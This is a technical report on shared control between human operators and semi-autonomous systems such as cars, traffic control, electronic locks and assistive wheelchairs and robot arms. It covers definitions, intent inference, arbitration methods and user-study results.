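# Shared control between people and semi-autonomous cyber-physical systems: design challenges and research agenda

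## What shared control is, and four systems that need it

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller operate a machine together. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system share control of a car when both turn the steering wheel. Engineers often use the term more loosely, for when the person and the controller take turns, or when the person sets a goal and the controller carries it out. They usually call the person the operator and the controller the automation. Research began in the 1960s with robot arms for space and the deep sea, and later spread to aircraft, surgical robots, cars and wheelchairs.

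The machines involved are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense, decide and act on physical things. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2017, describes their operation as a loop. Sensors measure some property of the surroundings, a computer calculates a response, and motors or switches change that property, which alters the next measurement. Timing matters throughout the loop because a correct command can do harm if it arrives late. One cyber-physical system can also be part of another, as a car is part of a city's traffic system.

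NIST distinguishes four roles for people in this loop. A person may control the system or be a "partner in control", use it, consume its output, or be measured and acted upon by it. A motorist at a red light has two of these roles, as partner in control of the car and as an object of the traffic system. Official definitions differ on whether people are parts of the system. NIST's glossary entry for *cyber physical systems* gives two definitions. One lists human components beside digital, analog and physical ones, while the other, from an international standard, mentions only computation and physical processes. The definition that includes people is more useful for shared control, because the operator's behavior helps determine what the machine does next.

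### Four systems

In a driver-assisted car with adaptive cruise control, sensors track the vehicle ahead and software works the throttle and brakes to hold a set gap. The driver chooses the gap with a button and can take a foot off the pedal, but still has to watch the road. According to *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018), bad weather weakens the tracking, the sensors lose the car ahead on sharp bends and roundabouts, and the system can brake only so hard. Many cars also steer to stay in their lane, with similar limits.

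In a road-traffic system, detectors count vehicles, software forecasts the flow, and controllers change the signals without anyone approving each green light. Control-room staff watch maps and camera images, and may impose a different signal plan or close a lane for a crash, a football match or an ambulance. *Elaborating the Human Aspect of the NIST Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffor, Wollman and colleagues, 2018) uses city traffic management to show why designers must consider interactions with people as well as the predictive software. Those people include thousands of drivers who did not choose to take part and who may ignore a sign or all take the same detour.

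A building's electronic locks do simpler work. A reader takes a card number or a code, a controller compares it with a list of permissions and hours, and the lock opens or stays shut. A security manager writes the list, and a guard can admit a visitor who has no card or lock every door in an emergency. Sensing is limited, since the controller receives a card number but no evidence of who is holding the card. Locks appear less often than vehicles in research on shared control, but the trade press has connected them to cyber-physical systems. SecurityInfoWatch's *NIST's Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Framework* presented NIST's framework to the physical-security industry as a way to align the industry's terms with those of computer security.

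The powered wheelchair is the most intimate of the four cases because it carries the operator's body. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for tight spaces in which the user commands a preferred velocity and software converts it into a smooth motion that avoids collisions and stays within what the motors can do. For people who cannot work a joystick, researchers have built chairs that read electrical brain activity through the scalp, for example while the user imagines moving a limb. These signals are slow and often misread, so the chair's sensors and software have to supply much of the detail that a joystick would have provided.

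### Supervisory, traded and shared control

Supervisory control is the oldest of the three terms. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained it in IEEE Spectrum (1967). In the best remote manipulators of the time, a "slave" arm copied the motion of a "master" arm moved by the operator and sent back any resistance it met. This tight coupling works over short distances, but an operator on Earth who moves an arm on the Moon sees the result more than two seconds later, and by then the arm may have hit something. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a computer at the remote site that makes limited decisions by itself while a person supervises from a distance. They also saw reason for looser coupling when an operator has a disability or other tasks to attend to, which describes the wheelchair user and the control-room worker fairly well.

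Supervisory control does not specify who is doing what at a given moment. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished sharing control, in which the person and the computer are active at the same time, from trading control, in which one is active and then the other. A computer that shares control can relieve the operator of effort or extend what the operator can do. In traded control, it can serve as a backup or temporarily replace the operator.

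Traded control, in which pilot and autopilot alternate, became normal in aviation, and so did its problems. Pilots could lose practice, rely too much on the autopilot, or lose track of what the aircraft was doing. Many researchers took up shared control hoping to avoid these problems by keeping the operator active. Abbink and colleagues share this hope but concede that solid evidence for it was lacking when they wrote.

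They also found that the field had no agreed definition of shared control, and proposed one. Their definition requires the person and the robot (a word they also apply to cars and wheelchairs) to act together in time, within a continuing cycle of perception and action. The task must be dynamic, and either party must be able to perform it alone "under ideal circumstances." The resulting action, decision or plan can differ from what either would have produced alone.

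Shared control excludes full automation and manual control, because both a person and a machine must be in the cycle. It also excludes turn-taking, because the two must act at the same time. In turn-taking, the operator leaves the task and later has to resume it, which is a different design problem. A lane-departure buzzer doesn't qualify because it adds to what the driver perceives but does not act on the car, so it supports only half of the cycle. Software that only recommends a decision is excluded for the same reason. Abbink and colleagues also exclude stability control in high-performance aircraft and cars when it makes corrections too fast for any human, since the person could not do that task if the computer failed.

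The last exclusion fits poorly with what the definition includes. Exoskeletons, robotic prostheses and intelligent wheelchairs all count as shared control, although many of their users could not perform the task unaided. The definition can include them only through the phrase "under ideal circumstances", and it is not obvious why that phrase should cover a paralyzed user but not a pilot limited by slow human reflexes. The definition is clearest on timing, where it agrees with Sheridan and Verplank.

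### Rival usages

Whether adaptive cruise control counts as shared control depends on the definition. In 1989 Sheridan described shared control as a person supervising some variables and directly controlling others. A driver who steers while the car regulates its own speed fits that description. Abbink and colleagues class the same arrangement as traded control, because the driver has handed over the whole job of following the vehicle ahead. Both classifications are accurate, because Sheridan's definition applies to the driving task as a whole and the later one applies to each part of it separately.

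Other writers place shared control on a scale. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) puts direct control, with no automated help, at one end and supervisory control at the other. Selvaggio and colleagues report the classical grouping, in which shared control covers everything in between. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues) traces the phrase "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where the computer observed the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and acted accordingly. Space engineers at that time counted both shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control.

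The term "shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years after "shared control", with projects such as ROTEX, a German robot arm for space that ran its own sensor-guided movements in tasks like turning a shaft. Engineers of that period used the two terms interchangeably. In 2021, Selvaggio and colleagues proposed distinguishing them by who adjusts the balance between human and machine. They call a system shared control if a person fixes or tunes the weight given to each side's commands, and shared autonomy if the robot adjusts that weight itself, based on its estimate of the person's intentions or of the surroundings. This difference matters in design because an operator may be surprised by a machine whose influence changes without a command. However, the separate terms have not caught on. In a later survey, Hagenow and colleagues, with Selvaggio as second author, argue that both terms will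 probably stay popular and treat them as synonyms.

The same survey suggests how loosely researchers use the term "shared control". It covers 195 papers on shared control or shared autonomy, published from 2020 to 2024 in three general robotics venues. Thirty-two blend the inputs of person and machine, which nearly everyone would call shared control. But 14 use supervisory control and 12 use traded control, although the strict definition excludes turn-taking. *Towards a Modeling Framework for Shared Control Cyber Physical Systems*, a position paper, observes that almost every system at a 2013 workshop on shared control would have counted as cyber-physical, and that researchers in different domains describe the same principle in entirely different language.

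This report has to cover supervisory, traded and shared control together because a single operator can pass through all three in a few minutes, for example during an ordinary drive. "Shared control" without qualification means that the operator and the automation act on the same task at the same time.

### One journey at three levels

Suppose a driver crosses a city to visit a hospital. Choosing the ring road over the center is a strategic decision, which concerns the route and the sequence of maneuvers it requires. Joining the ring road is a tactical task, in which the driver checks the next lane, matches the speed of the traffic and picks a gap. Holding the lane and the distance to the car ahead is an operational task that takes constant small corrections. Pilots call the same three levels navigation, guidance and control. Abbink and colleagues add an execution level beneath them, where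 muscles or motors produce the movement, and each level sets the goals for the one below.

Control can take a different form at each level. On the way to the hospital, navigation software suggests a route and the driver accepts it, so the driver makes the strategic decision with advice. On the ring road, the driver hands control of speed to the cruise control, which is traded control at the operational level. Steering is also at the operational level, but control of it is shared because the driver and the lane-keeping system both apply force to the wheel (haptic shared control). If the driver then signals a lane change and the car carries it out, the driver chooses the maneuver and the car does all the steering. At a roundabout, the cruise control loses track of the car ahead and the driver takes back control of speed.

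*Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* (Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues, 2017) describes two experimental concepts for organizing these combinations. The "H-Mode" is modeled on a rider and a well-trained horse, and the driver can choose a tight or a loose rein. With a tight rein, the driver steers while the automation gives hints through the controls. With a loose rein, the automation leads and the driver starts the maneuvers. A third setting, the secured rein, gives the automation full control for a time. "Conduct-by-wire" has a fixed division of labor. The driver selects maneuvers from an interface, and the automation controls all steering and speed until it reaches a limit and the driver has to take over.

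Flemisch and colleagues also use the levels to distinguish shared control from cooperation. In their example, two people carrying a table share control in the narrow sense, because both hold it and move it. A third person who calls out where to turn influences the table without touching it, and so cooperates at the higher levels. Cooperation is the broad term, and shared control is its "sharp end", where joint work acts directly on the world. David Abbink is an author of both this 2017 paper, which centers shared control on the operational level, and the 2018 definition, which allows it at every level. Suppose the user's signal and the sensors of a brain-controlled wheelchair together determine whether it turns at the next doorway. Under the 2018 definition, this is shared control at the tactical level, but it fits more naturally under cooperative guidance in the 2017 scheme.

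With the levels in hand, the four systems separate quite clearly.

| System | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assisted car | Driver chooses the route, with advice | Driver chooses lane and following distance | Speed traded to the automation; steering shared or traded |
| Road traffic | Officials set priorities, such as buses before cars | Software selects signal plans; staff supervise and override | Controllers switch the lights |
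| Electronic locks | Security manager decides who may enter and when | Controller applies the list; guard makes exceptions | Controller releases the lock; a person works the door |
| Powered wheelchair | User chooses the destination | Shared in brain-controlled chairs; otherwise mostly the user's | Joystick command shared with collision avoidance |

The wheelchair comes closest to shared control in the strict sense, and the car meets that definition part of the time. Traffic control is mainly supervisory, with one room of people responsible for many signals. Locks barely fit a definition that requires a dynamic task, since a door is either open or shut. They belong in the comparison because the interesting conflict is over who has the right to decide, and that depends on rules rather than on force and reflexes, as it does at a steering wheel.

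### Why full automation does not remove the problem

Machines have already made the operator unnecessary for some tasks, but that doesn't mean shared control is only a transitional stage. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues accepted full automation where designers can predict the surroundings accurately and tolerate the failures, as on a conveyor belt, but called it "a myth" that robots can be fully autonomous always and everywhere. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers through several cities. This shows that a car can drive itself in traffic, but not that it can do so always and everywhere, because the taxis work within an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and speeds for which their makers designed them. The limits of that domain can also shift during a trip, since rain can reduce what a sensor detects on a road that the car handled well an hour earlier.

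When a driverless vehicle stops in front of something its software cannot resolve, a person may have to look through its cameras remotely and suggest a way around. This is remote assistance, and its structure resembles what Ferrell and Sheridan proposed for the Moon, where a machine would make limited decisions of its own under a distant supervisor. The human work has moved from the driver's seat to a control room, where the helper sees less than a driver would and may be responsible for several vehicles.

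Better engineering can reduce both of those difficulties, but it helps less when people want to make the decision themselves. Abbink and colleagues note that a fully automated controller will often outperform any arrangement that includes the user of a brain-controlled device, both on measures such as speed and on simple test tasks. Yet users often prefer to have authority over the device, and the purpose of a wheelchair is to let someone go where they want, when they want. Abbink and colleagues put safety ahead of this preference and would let users override the assistance only in situations that are not critical to safety, so someone still has to decide which situations those are.

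## How the machine infers what the person wants

A wheelchair or robot arm can help its user reach a goal only if its software has an estimate of that goal. The user could state the goal by voice or on a screen, but this becomes tiresome and is often impossible to do precisely. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of where to set an object down and how large a bite of food to cut. Designers therefore try to infer the goal from the commands the user already gives, which is hard because those commands carry very little information.

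### Few inputs, many movements

An assistive arm has to move its hand in three directions, turn it about three axes, and open and close the fingers. The joystick that comes with Kinova's JACO arm tilts along two axes and twists about a third, so it controls only three of these seven movements at a time. The user presses buttons to switch between modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers.

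Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a robot arm every day at home. All three had trouble with the modes. They often left tasks such as eating to their caregivers because the tasks took too many movements, and they struggled to remember which mode the arm was in. The researchers then timed six able-bodied people using a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. These participants spent, on average, 17.4% of the task time changing modes. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, give the figure as about 18%.

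The measurement counts all the time the joystick was idle around a mode change, so it includes thinking as well as pressing buttons. The sample was small (six people), but the share was fairly consistent across users and tasks. Participants did not get significantly faster at switching over half an hour, in which they averaged more than 100 switches.

Herlant and colleagues also tested software that changes the mode for the user. In a simulated world with one mode for horizontal movement and one for vertical, they computed which mode was quicker at every position, and the software switched to that mode when the user entered a new region. Users felt comfortable with this and said the switches came where they would have made them. But the calculation requires a known goal, which the experimenters had fixed, so in someone's kitchen the software would first have to infer the goal.

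Software can also change what the joystick does. It can combine several of the arm's basic movements into one that suits the situation, and offer the user a few such combinations. When Kronhardt and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, participants changed modes less often, but they did not finish sooner or report less effort. The joystick's changing function confused them, and they had trouble predicting what the arm would do.

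Brain-controlled wheelchairs and devices that read the electrical activity of muscles get even less information from the user than a joystick provides. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, warn that both kinds of signal vary a great deal, even within one person. They recommend combining several kinds of signal and continually recalibrating the system to its user. Good inference also matters more for these devices. A joystick user could often finish the task alone, if slowly, but Hagenow and colleagues observe that raw brain or muscle signals are typically not enough to complete it.

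### Updating the odds

Some systems use a neural network that maps signals directly to intentions. Farhadi and colleagues report that these can be very accurate with enough training data, but struggle with intentions that the data did not include and offer little explanation of their errors. Probabilistic methods are easier to interpret. They keep a probability for every possible goal and revise it after each command, using Bayes' rule:

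P(goal | commands) ∝ P(commands | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the commands arrive. P(commands | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of those commands if the user has that goal. The software multiplies the two for each goal on its list. Because the sign ∝ means "proportional to", it then rescales the products to add up to 1. These become the priors for the next command.

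Suppose a wheelchair user faces two doorways, A and B, and the software starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A user who wants A pushes the joystick toward A 75% of the time. A user who wants B still pushes toward A 25% of the time, because of tremor, haste or the need to steer around something. After one push toward A, the software multiplies each doorway's starting probability by the probability of that push, which gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for A and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for B. It then rescales these to add up to 1, giving 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A second push toward A raises the probability of A to 0.90, and a third raises it to 0.96.

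The same numbers apply to a brain-signal decoder that tells left from right correctly 75% of the time. If the decoder were right only 60% of the time, each command would be 1.5 times as likely under the correct goal as under the other, and the software would need eight consistent commands to reach a probability of 0.96.

Suppose the user changes their mind after three pushes and heads for B. Each push toward B divides the odds by three, so it takes three pushes to bring the estimate back to 0.5 and a fourth to make B the more likely goal.

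| Push | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Probability of A with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, toward A | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2, toward A | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 3, toward A | 27 : 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 4, toward B | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 5, toward B | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 6, toward B | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows that the problem is general. If the software works with logarithms, each command adds to a running total for each goal, and earlier commands never lose weight. A steady command therefore raises the confidence without limit, and a user who switches goals must put about as much effort into the new one as they had put into the old one before the estimate changes. The confidence can build quickly because software that reads the joystick 50 times a second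 counts each reading as new evidence, even though the person has made only one decision.

Their proposed fix is to shrink the old total before adding the new evidence: total = *k* × old total + new evidence, with *k* between 0 and 1. The last column of the table uses *k* = 0.5. A single push toward B is now enough to make B slightly more likely than A, but the probability of A can never exceed 0.90, however long the user pushes toward it. Choosing *k* therefore means trading steadiness against a quick response when the user changes their mind.

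The likelihoods must come from a model of how people drive. A common model assumes that people usually choose commands that bring them closer to their goal, but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of command *u* at position *x* for goal *g* is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* measures how good *u* is for reaching *g* from *x*, and β represents the user's precision. At β = 0 the commands are random and give no information about the goal, while a very large β describes a perfect driver. If a designer sets β for a steady hand and the user has a tremor, the software will treat involuntary movements as strong evidence of the user's goal.

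The software must also exclude the effects of its own assistance from the evidence. Some methods infer the goal from the path the machine has taken, which is simpler than tracking every command. But Javdani and colleagues point out that once the machine is assisting, it produces part of that path itself. If a system steers toward goal A and then counts that movement as evidence for A, it will keep raising its estimate of the probability that A is the goal, even without further input from the user. Javdani and colleagues use only the user's inputs in their own method.

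### Helping before the goal is clear

Many systems predict a single goal and begin to help only when its probability passes some threshold. If the possible goals are close together, this may not happen until the user has almost arrived. But if a wheelchair user could be heading for either of two doorways at the end of a corridor, the chair could help them drive down the corridor straight away, since both routes include it.

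Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a control method on this idea. For each movement the machine could make, the software estimates the remaining penalty, such as travel time, for every goal. It weights each penalty by the probability of that goal, adds them up and picks the movement with the lowest total. Suppose driving straight ahead would leave 5 seconds of travel to either door, while turning toward A would leave 4 seconds to A and 10 to B. When A has a probability of 0.75, the expected travel time is 5 seconds for going straight and 5.5 for turning, so the chair goes straight. At 0.90, the expected time for turning falls to 4.6 seconds, so the chair turns.

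A full solution would also consider what the user's later commands might reveal about the goal, but this takes too much computation. The method instead assumes that the goal will become clear at the next step, an approximation called hindsight optimization. As a result, the machine never moves just to see how the user reacts. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since earlier work suggests that people get frustrated when a machine uses them as a source of answers.

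Two studies compared the method with a system that predicts one goal first and then blends its own commands with the user's. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block or a cup. They were faster with the multiple-goal method and moved the joystick less. But they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own". They also tended to prefer the older system, although the difference was not statistically significant.

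The second study used a harder task, in which participants guided a fork to one of three bites of food on a plate. The most awkward part, turning the fork to point down, came at the start. The predict-first system was too uncertain to help 69% of the time, and its first help came after 29.4 seconds on average. The multiple-goal method turned the fork and moved toward all three bites at once. The 22 able-bodied people in the analysis succeeded more often and finished sooner with this method than with the predict-first system or the joystick alone. Eight of them never had to change modes. This time participants ranked the multiple-goal method above the predict-first system, even though they again felt less in control. The timing of the help seems to have mattered a good deal. One user complained that the predict-first system lined up the arm only after the user had done most of the hard work.

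### Movements the user cannot produce

In the feeding study, when the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, some users tried to correct the fork, but the assistance kept moving it back to the wrong place. Aronson and Short show mathematically why this kind of assistance can limit what a user is able to do.

The software scores each possible movement for every goal on its list, weights the scores by the goals' probabilities and picks the movement with the best total. If one movement scores worse than another for every listed goal, the software will never choose it, whatever the probabilities are. The user's commands only affect the probabilities, so no command can produce that movement. The movements that remain available form what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is better for one goal without being worse for another.

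On an open floor, the limit has a simple shape. Imagine a room with three doors, all of them on the list, and assume that the software scores a movement by how directly it heads for each door. If the chair is outside the triangle between the doors, it moves toward the triangle whatever the user does. Once inside, it can get to any point but cannot leave. With only two doors, the triangle shrinks to the line between them. Someone who wants to look out of a window on the far side of the room cannot get there, because the window is not on the list. (The general term for the triangle is the convex hull of the goals.)

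Inside the triangle, the user controls the chair only indirectly. The chair settles at the average position of the doors, weighted by their probabilities. With two doors and a probability of 0.75 for A, it stops three quarters of the way from B to A. A user who wants to stop and talk to someone between the doors has to push the joystick back and forth until the probabilities balance at the right point. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest it may explain why some users dislike assistance that improves their results.

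The proof applies when the assistance alone determines the movement. In the grasping and feeding experiments, the arm added the user's velocity command to the assistance, so the user could oppose the assistance. This weakens the limit, but anyone with a goal the machine hasn't listed still has to work against it.

Assistance can also restrict movement without inferring any goal. In *Giving Sense to Inputs*, Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft describe a robot arm that learns a task from two demonstrations. These define a tube-shaped region, and the hand travels along it by itself. The user shifts the hand across the tube with a two-axis joystick, so a wheelchair-style control is enough to guide an arm with six kinds of movement. In pilot tests, people loading a washing machine wanted to push hanging clothes farther in than the tube allowed, so the designers permitted short movements outside it.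 Three wheelchair users later scored 9, 9 and 10 out of 10 at loading the machine, but the arm still could not reach clothes or objects that fell well outside the tube.

### Generative models and goals without a list

A system that recognized goals for itself would not need a list of them from the designer. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot arm that finds candidate objects with a camera on its wrist. A study with 18 users compared it with plain joystick control and with a system given the list in advance, sometimes with goals missing or wrong.

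A machine can find objects with a camera, but to infer what a person wants, it may also need information about how people use them. If someone steers a jar of pasta toward a laptop and a cooking pot, and the laptop is closer, software that considers only distance will choose the laptop. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for vision-language models, whose training on images and text gives them a good deal of ordinary knowledge about objects.

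In one system, the user drives a mobile robot while a model runs in the background. The model first lists plausible actions, such as pouring the pasta into the pot, and leaves out impossible ones, such as putting something down with an empty hand. It then picks the most likely action based on the robot's recent movements. The software runs this step several times in parallel and offers to perform the action only if enough of the answers match. The user accepts or refuses with a key press, and if the user accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself.

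Thirteen able-bodied participants tried the system on three multi-step household tasks. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when they drove the robot without help. The success rate was 45.0% with a Bayesian method that inferred the target from the history of the user's inputs, and 40.3% with a method based on distance. Both methods did worse than no help, so a wrong guess can leave the user worse off than no guess. But the comparison is weak evidence against Bayes' rule, because the Bayesian system lacked information about what the objects were for, which a designer could supply through the prior.

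*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. Its prior comes from a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a spoken instruction directly into robot movements. The user's joystick command is the evidence, and the software combines it with the prior using the rule from the doorway example, applied to movements instead of destinations. A single setting determines how far the joystick outweighs the model.

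Song and colleagues chose this arrangement because such models often identify the task correctly but handle contact poorly. The model they used succeeds in 46.95% of trials on RoboArena, a robot benchmark, when working alone. Their arm therefore moves to the object by itself and prompts the user to guide the grasp or release. In tests where participants rearranged objects to match a picture, they found that shared control had a higher success rate than the model alone and a lower workload than the joystick alone.

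Language models may also reduce the time lost to mode switching. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the control mode from the context of the task, whereas earlier automatic methods needed rules or training for each task. *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation* describes how the user's corrections can improve later choices. *I See What You Want* (2026) treats intent as a hierarchy and decodes it from the visual history of the operator's actions.

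Other generative models deal with movement. Some learn from demonstrations how to turn one or two joystick axes into coordinated motion of the whole arm. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, can correct a clumsy command by treating it as a noisy version of a good one. Hagenow and colleagues welcome these methods but describe robot autonomy based on generative models as still brittle, which limits its use where safety matters. Agreement among a model's answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may misread a scene the same way every time.

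### Efficiency and agency

How much help people want is a separate question from how well the machine infers their goals. Kronhardt and colleagues cite a study in which people showed less stress when they controlled a robot arm manually than when it acted autonomously. In another study, autonomy reduced the effort of daily tasks but did not make users significantly more satisfied. Its investigators suggested that people with motor impairments may experience an autonomous robot as one more outside agent to depend on. In the feeding study, full autonomy was faster than the joystick and required no effort, yet participants tended to prefer the joystick. Some objected that they could not choose their food, and one said the autonomous arm "made me feel inadequate."

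The CoNav Chair, a powered wheelchair from the University of Michigan, lets the user influence the steering throughout the journey. The user picks a destination on a map, so the software does not have to infer it. The software estimates how much the user wants to steer from how often they move the joystick, and gives their commands more weight the more often they move it. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the chair with 21 able-bodied people on a course about 25 meters long in a narrow corridor, with eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures as obstacles. Each person drove the course twice with the joystick alone, twice in autonomous mode and twice with shared control.

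| Measure | Joystick only | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Mean path length | 26.0 m | 25.6 m | 25.3 m |
| Joystick use (rate of inputs) | 61.2% | none | 14.0% |
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Participants' favorite | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Shared control matched the speed of the autonomous mode and required far less steering than the joystick alone. Path length did not differ significantly between the modes, and shared control and the joystick did not differ significantly in the number of collisions. Participants rated both as safer than the autonomous mode.

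The study's design favors shared control in some ways. Everyone used the modes in the same order, with shared control last, so they had already driven the course four times. The autonomous mode performed poorly, with nearly four collisions per run, and a better one might have won some support. The completion times exclude nine runs that ended early at an obstacle, five of them under shared control. The participants did not need wheelchairs, and those who had used a joystick or a wheelchair before were more likely to prefer manual control, which suggests that experienced wheelchair users might be harder to persuade. Several people also complained of a lag, which led them to push harder and then overcorrect.

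The evidence is consistent with people accepting more help when a task is difficult and less when they can manage alone. If so, no fixed level of assistance will suit everyone, or even one person all day. One solution is to let users adjust the level themselves or have the software infer it from signs such as fatigue. Automatic adjustment saves users effort, but it adds another estimate that may be wrong. The people who tested Rajapakshe and colleagues' arm had simpler requests. Most wanted a pause button, and many wanted to control the arm's speed.

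Another approach is to make the help easy to override. Assistron takes the user's commands into account whenever the user moves the joystick, and CASPER acts only with the user's consent. Herlant and colleagues compared an automatic mode switch that the user could reverse with one that returned to the software's choice after every step. The reversible version leaves the decision with the user but requires an occasional button press.

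Overrides work less well for the people who most need assistance. If any movement of the joystick counts as an override, a tremor will trigger one. A person who controls a wheelchair through brain signals needs help because those signals are unreliable, but has to use the same signals to refuse it, so the software may misread the refusal too. A separate switch can solve this for users who can make one movement reliably, such as pressing a pad with the head.

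Over time, the machine can also influence the person's choices. Most experiments last less than an hour, while an assistive robot may stay in a home for years. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, so its owner gradually settles for coffee. Software that learned its priors from the owner's past choices would then infer a preference for coffee and offer it more readily.

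## How human and machine commands are combined

When a driver and a lane-keeping system both send steering commands, the car still needs a single steering angle. Engineers call the rule that turns two commands into one action arbitration. The rule also sets each side's control authority, or how much its command determines what the car does. Software can calculate a compromise between the commands, or a motor can turn the wheel while the driver holds it, so that the angle results from their combined forces.

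### Blending two commands

The simplest calculation is a weighted average, or linear blend:

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_a

Here u_h is the human's command, u_a is the automation's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 0.75 and the driver steers 10° left while the automation steers 4° left, the car steers 8.5° left. The driver has full control when α is 1, and the automation does when α is 0.

Some designers fix α or let the driver set it, while others have software adjust it during the drive. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) describes several rules for doing this. Under a risk-based rule, which engineers first developed for wheelchairs and industrial robots, the person has full control in safe situations, the automation takes over in dangerous ones, and the two share control in between. Other rules depend on the operator's state, such as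 distraction or drowsiness. Some of these use a U-shaped curve, on the theory that drivers need the most help when they have very little or far too much to do.

The weight can also depend on the automation's confidence. Giving the software more influence is easier to justify when it assigns its estimate of the user's goal a probability of 0.9 than when it assigns 0.6. These criteria can conflict. If a drowsy driver approaches a hazard that the sensors detect poorly, the drowsiness and the risk are reasons to lower α, but the automation's low confidence is a reason to raise it.

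A more serious problem arises when there are two good options. Suppose an obstacle appears in the road with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 20° left and the automation steers 20° right. If left is positive, equal weights give 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0, and the car drives straight into the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it. Giving the driver somewhat more weight may not be enough. With a driver weight of α = 0.7, the car steers 8° left. If it needs at least 15° to clear the obstacle, α must be at least 0.875.

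The average fails because the safe steering angles form two groups with a dangerous gap between them, so the software has to choose a side. Wang and colleagues mention methods that represent the combined command as a joint probability distribution, which can have a peak for each way around the obstacle. Software that picks one peak will avoid the obstacle, but it may pick the side the driver did not want.

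In an ordinary car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. Steer-by-wire replaces this shaft with sensors and motors, so software can blend the driver's command with the automation's, and the front wheels no longer have to follow the driver's hands. In the obstacle example, the driver could still get 20° left by turning the steering wheel to 60°, since 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. But the driver would have to know both the weight and the automation's command, and can't feel either. Abbink and colleagues objected in 2018 that this kind of blending gives the machine the final authority and hides its activity unless designers add feedback. They also warned that drivers may need a long time to adapt if the relation between the steering wheel and the tires keeps changing.

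Feedback alone may not solve this. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, discuss an experimental aircraft control in which the plane followed the automation's command whenever the pilot held the stick in the center. Moving the stick added the pilot's command to the automation's. The pilot could feel the automation's actions, but only as forces that pushed the stick away from the center and that the pilot had to resist. Abbink and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for the pilot to know when and how to disagree with the automation, because the pilot cannot tell what command it is giving the aircraft.

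Hidden automation can be useful when the operator has no reason to oppose it. In experimental systems for heart surgery, the robot's instruments move with the heartbeat while the surgeon works from a steady image. The surgeon and the automation control the instruments at the same time, but the surgeon does not need to feel every correction.

### Two torques on one wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor applies torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver's torque and the motor's torque add up, and the position of the wheel steers the car, as in manual driving. A common formula for the motor's torque is:

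torque = K(θ_ref − θ)

Here θ_ref is the angle the automation recommends, θ is the wheel's current angle, and K is the stiffness. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the recommended angle.

The stiffness K determines how much authority the automation has. Suppose K is 0.1 newton-meters (N·m) per degree. A driver who wants to hold the wheel 10° away from the recommended angle, θ_ref, has to apply 1 N·m, roughly the torque from a half-kilogram weight hung from the side of a typical steering wheel. If K doubles, the driver has to apply 2 N·m to hold the same angle. The driver steers manually when K is zero, and steering is automatic when K is so high that the driver cannot turn the wheel away from θ_ref.

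In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie tested a much weaker spring in a driving simulator. Its stiffness was 1.2 N·m per radian (about 0.02 N·m per degree), and they capped the torque at 0.82 N·m so that drivers could always overpower it. Eleven people drove at 15 miles per hour and tried to follow the center line, except where they had to steer around obstacles that the automation could not detect. The guidance improved their path-following by at least 30%. In separate trials, where the screen stayed blank unless drivers pressed a key for a one-second glimpse, they needed 29% less visual information with guidance.

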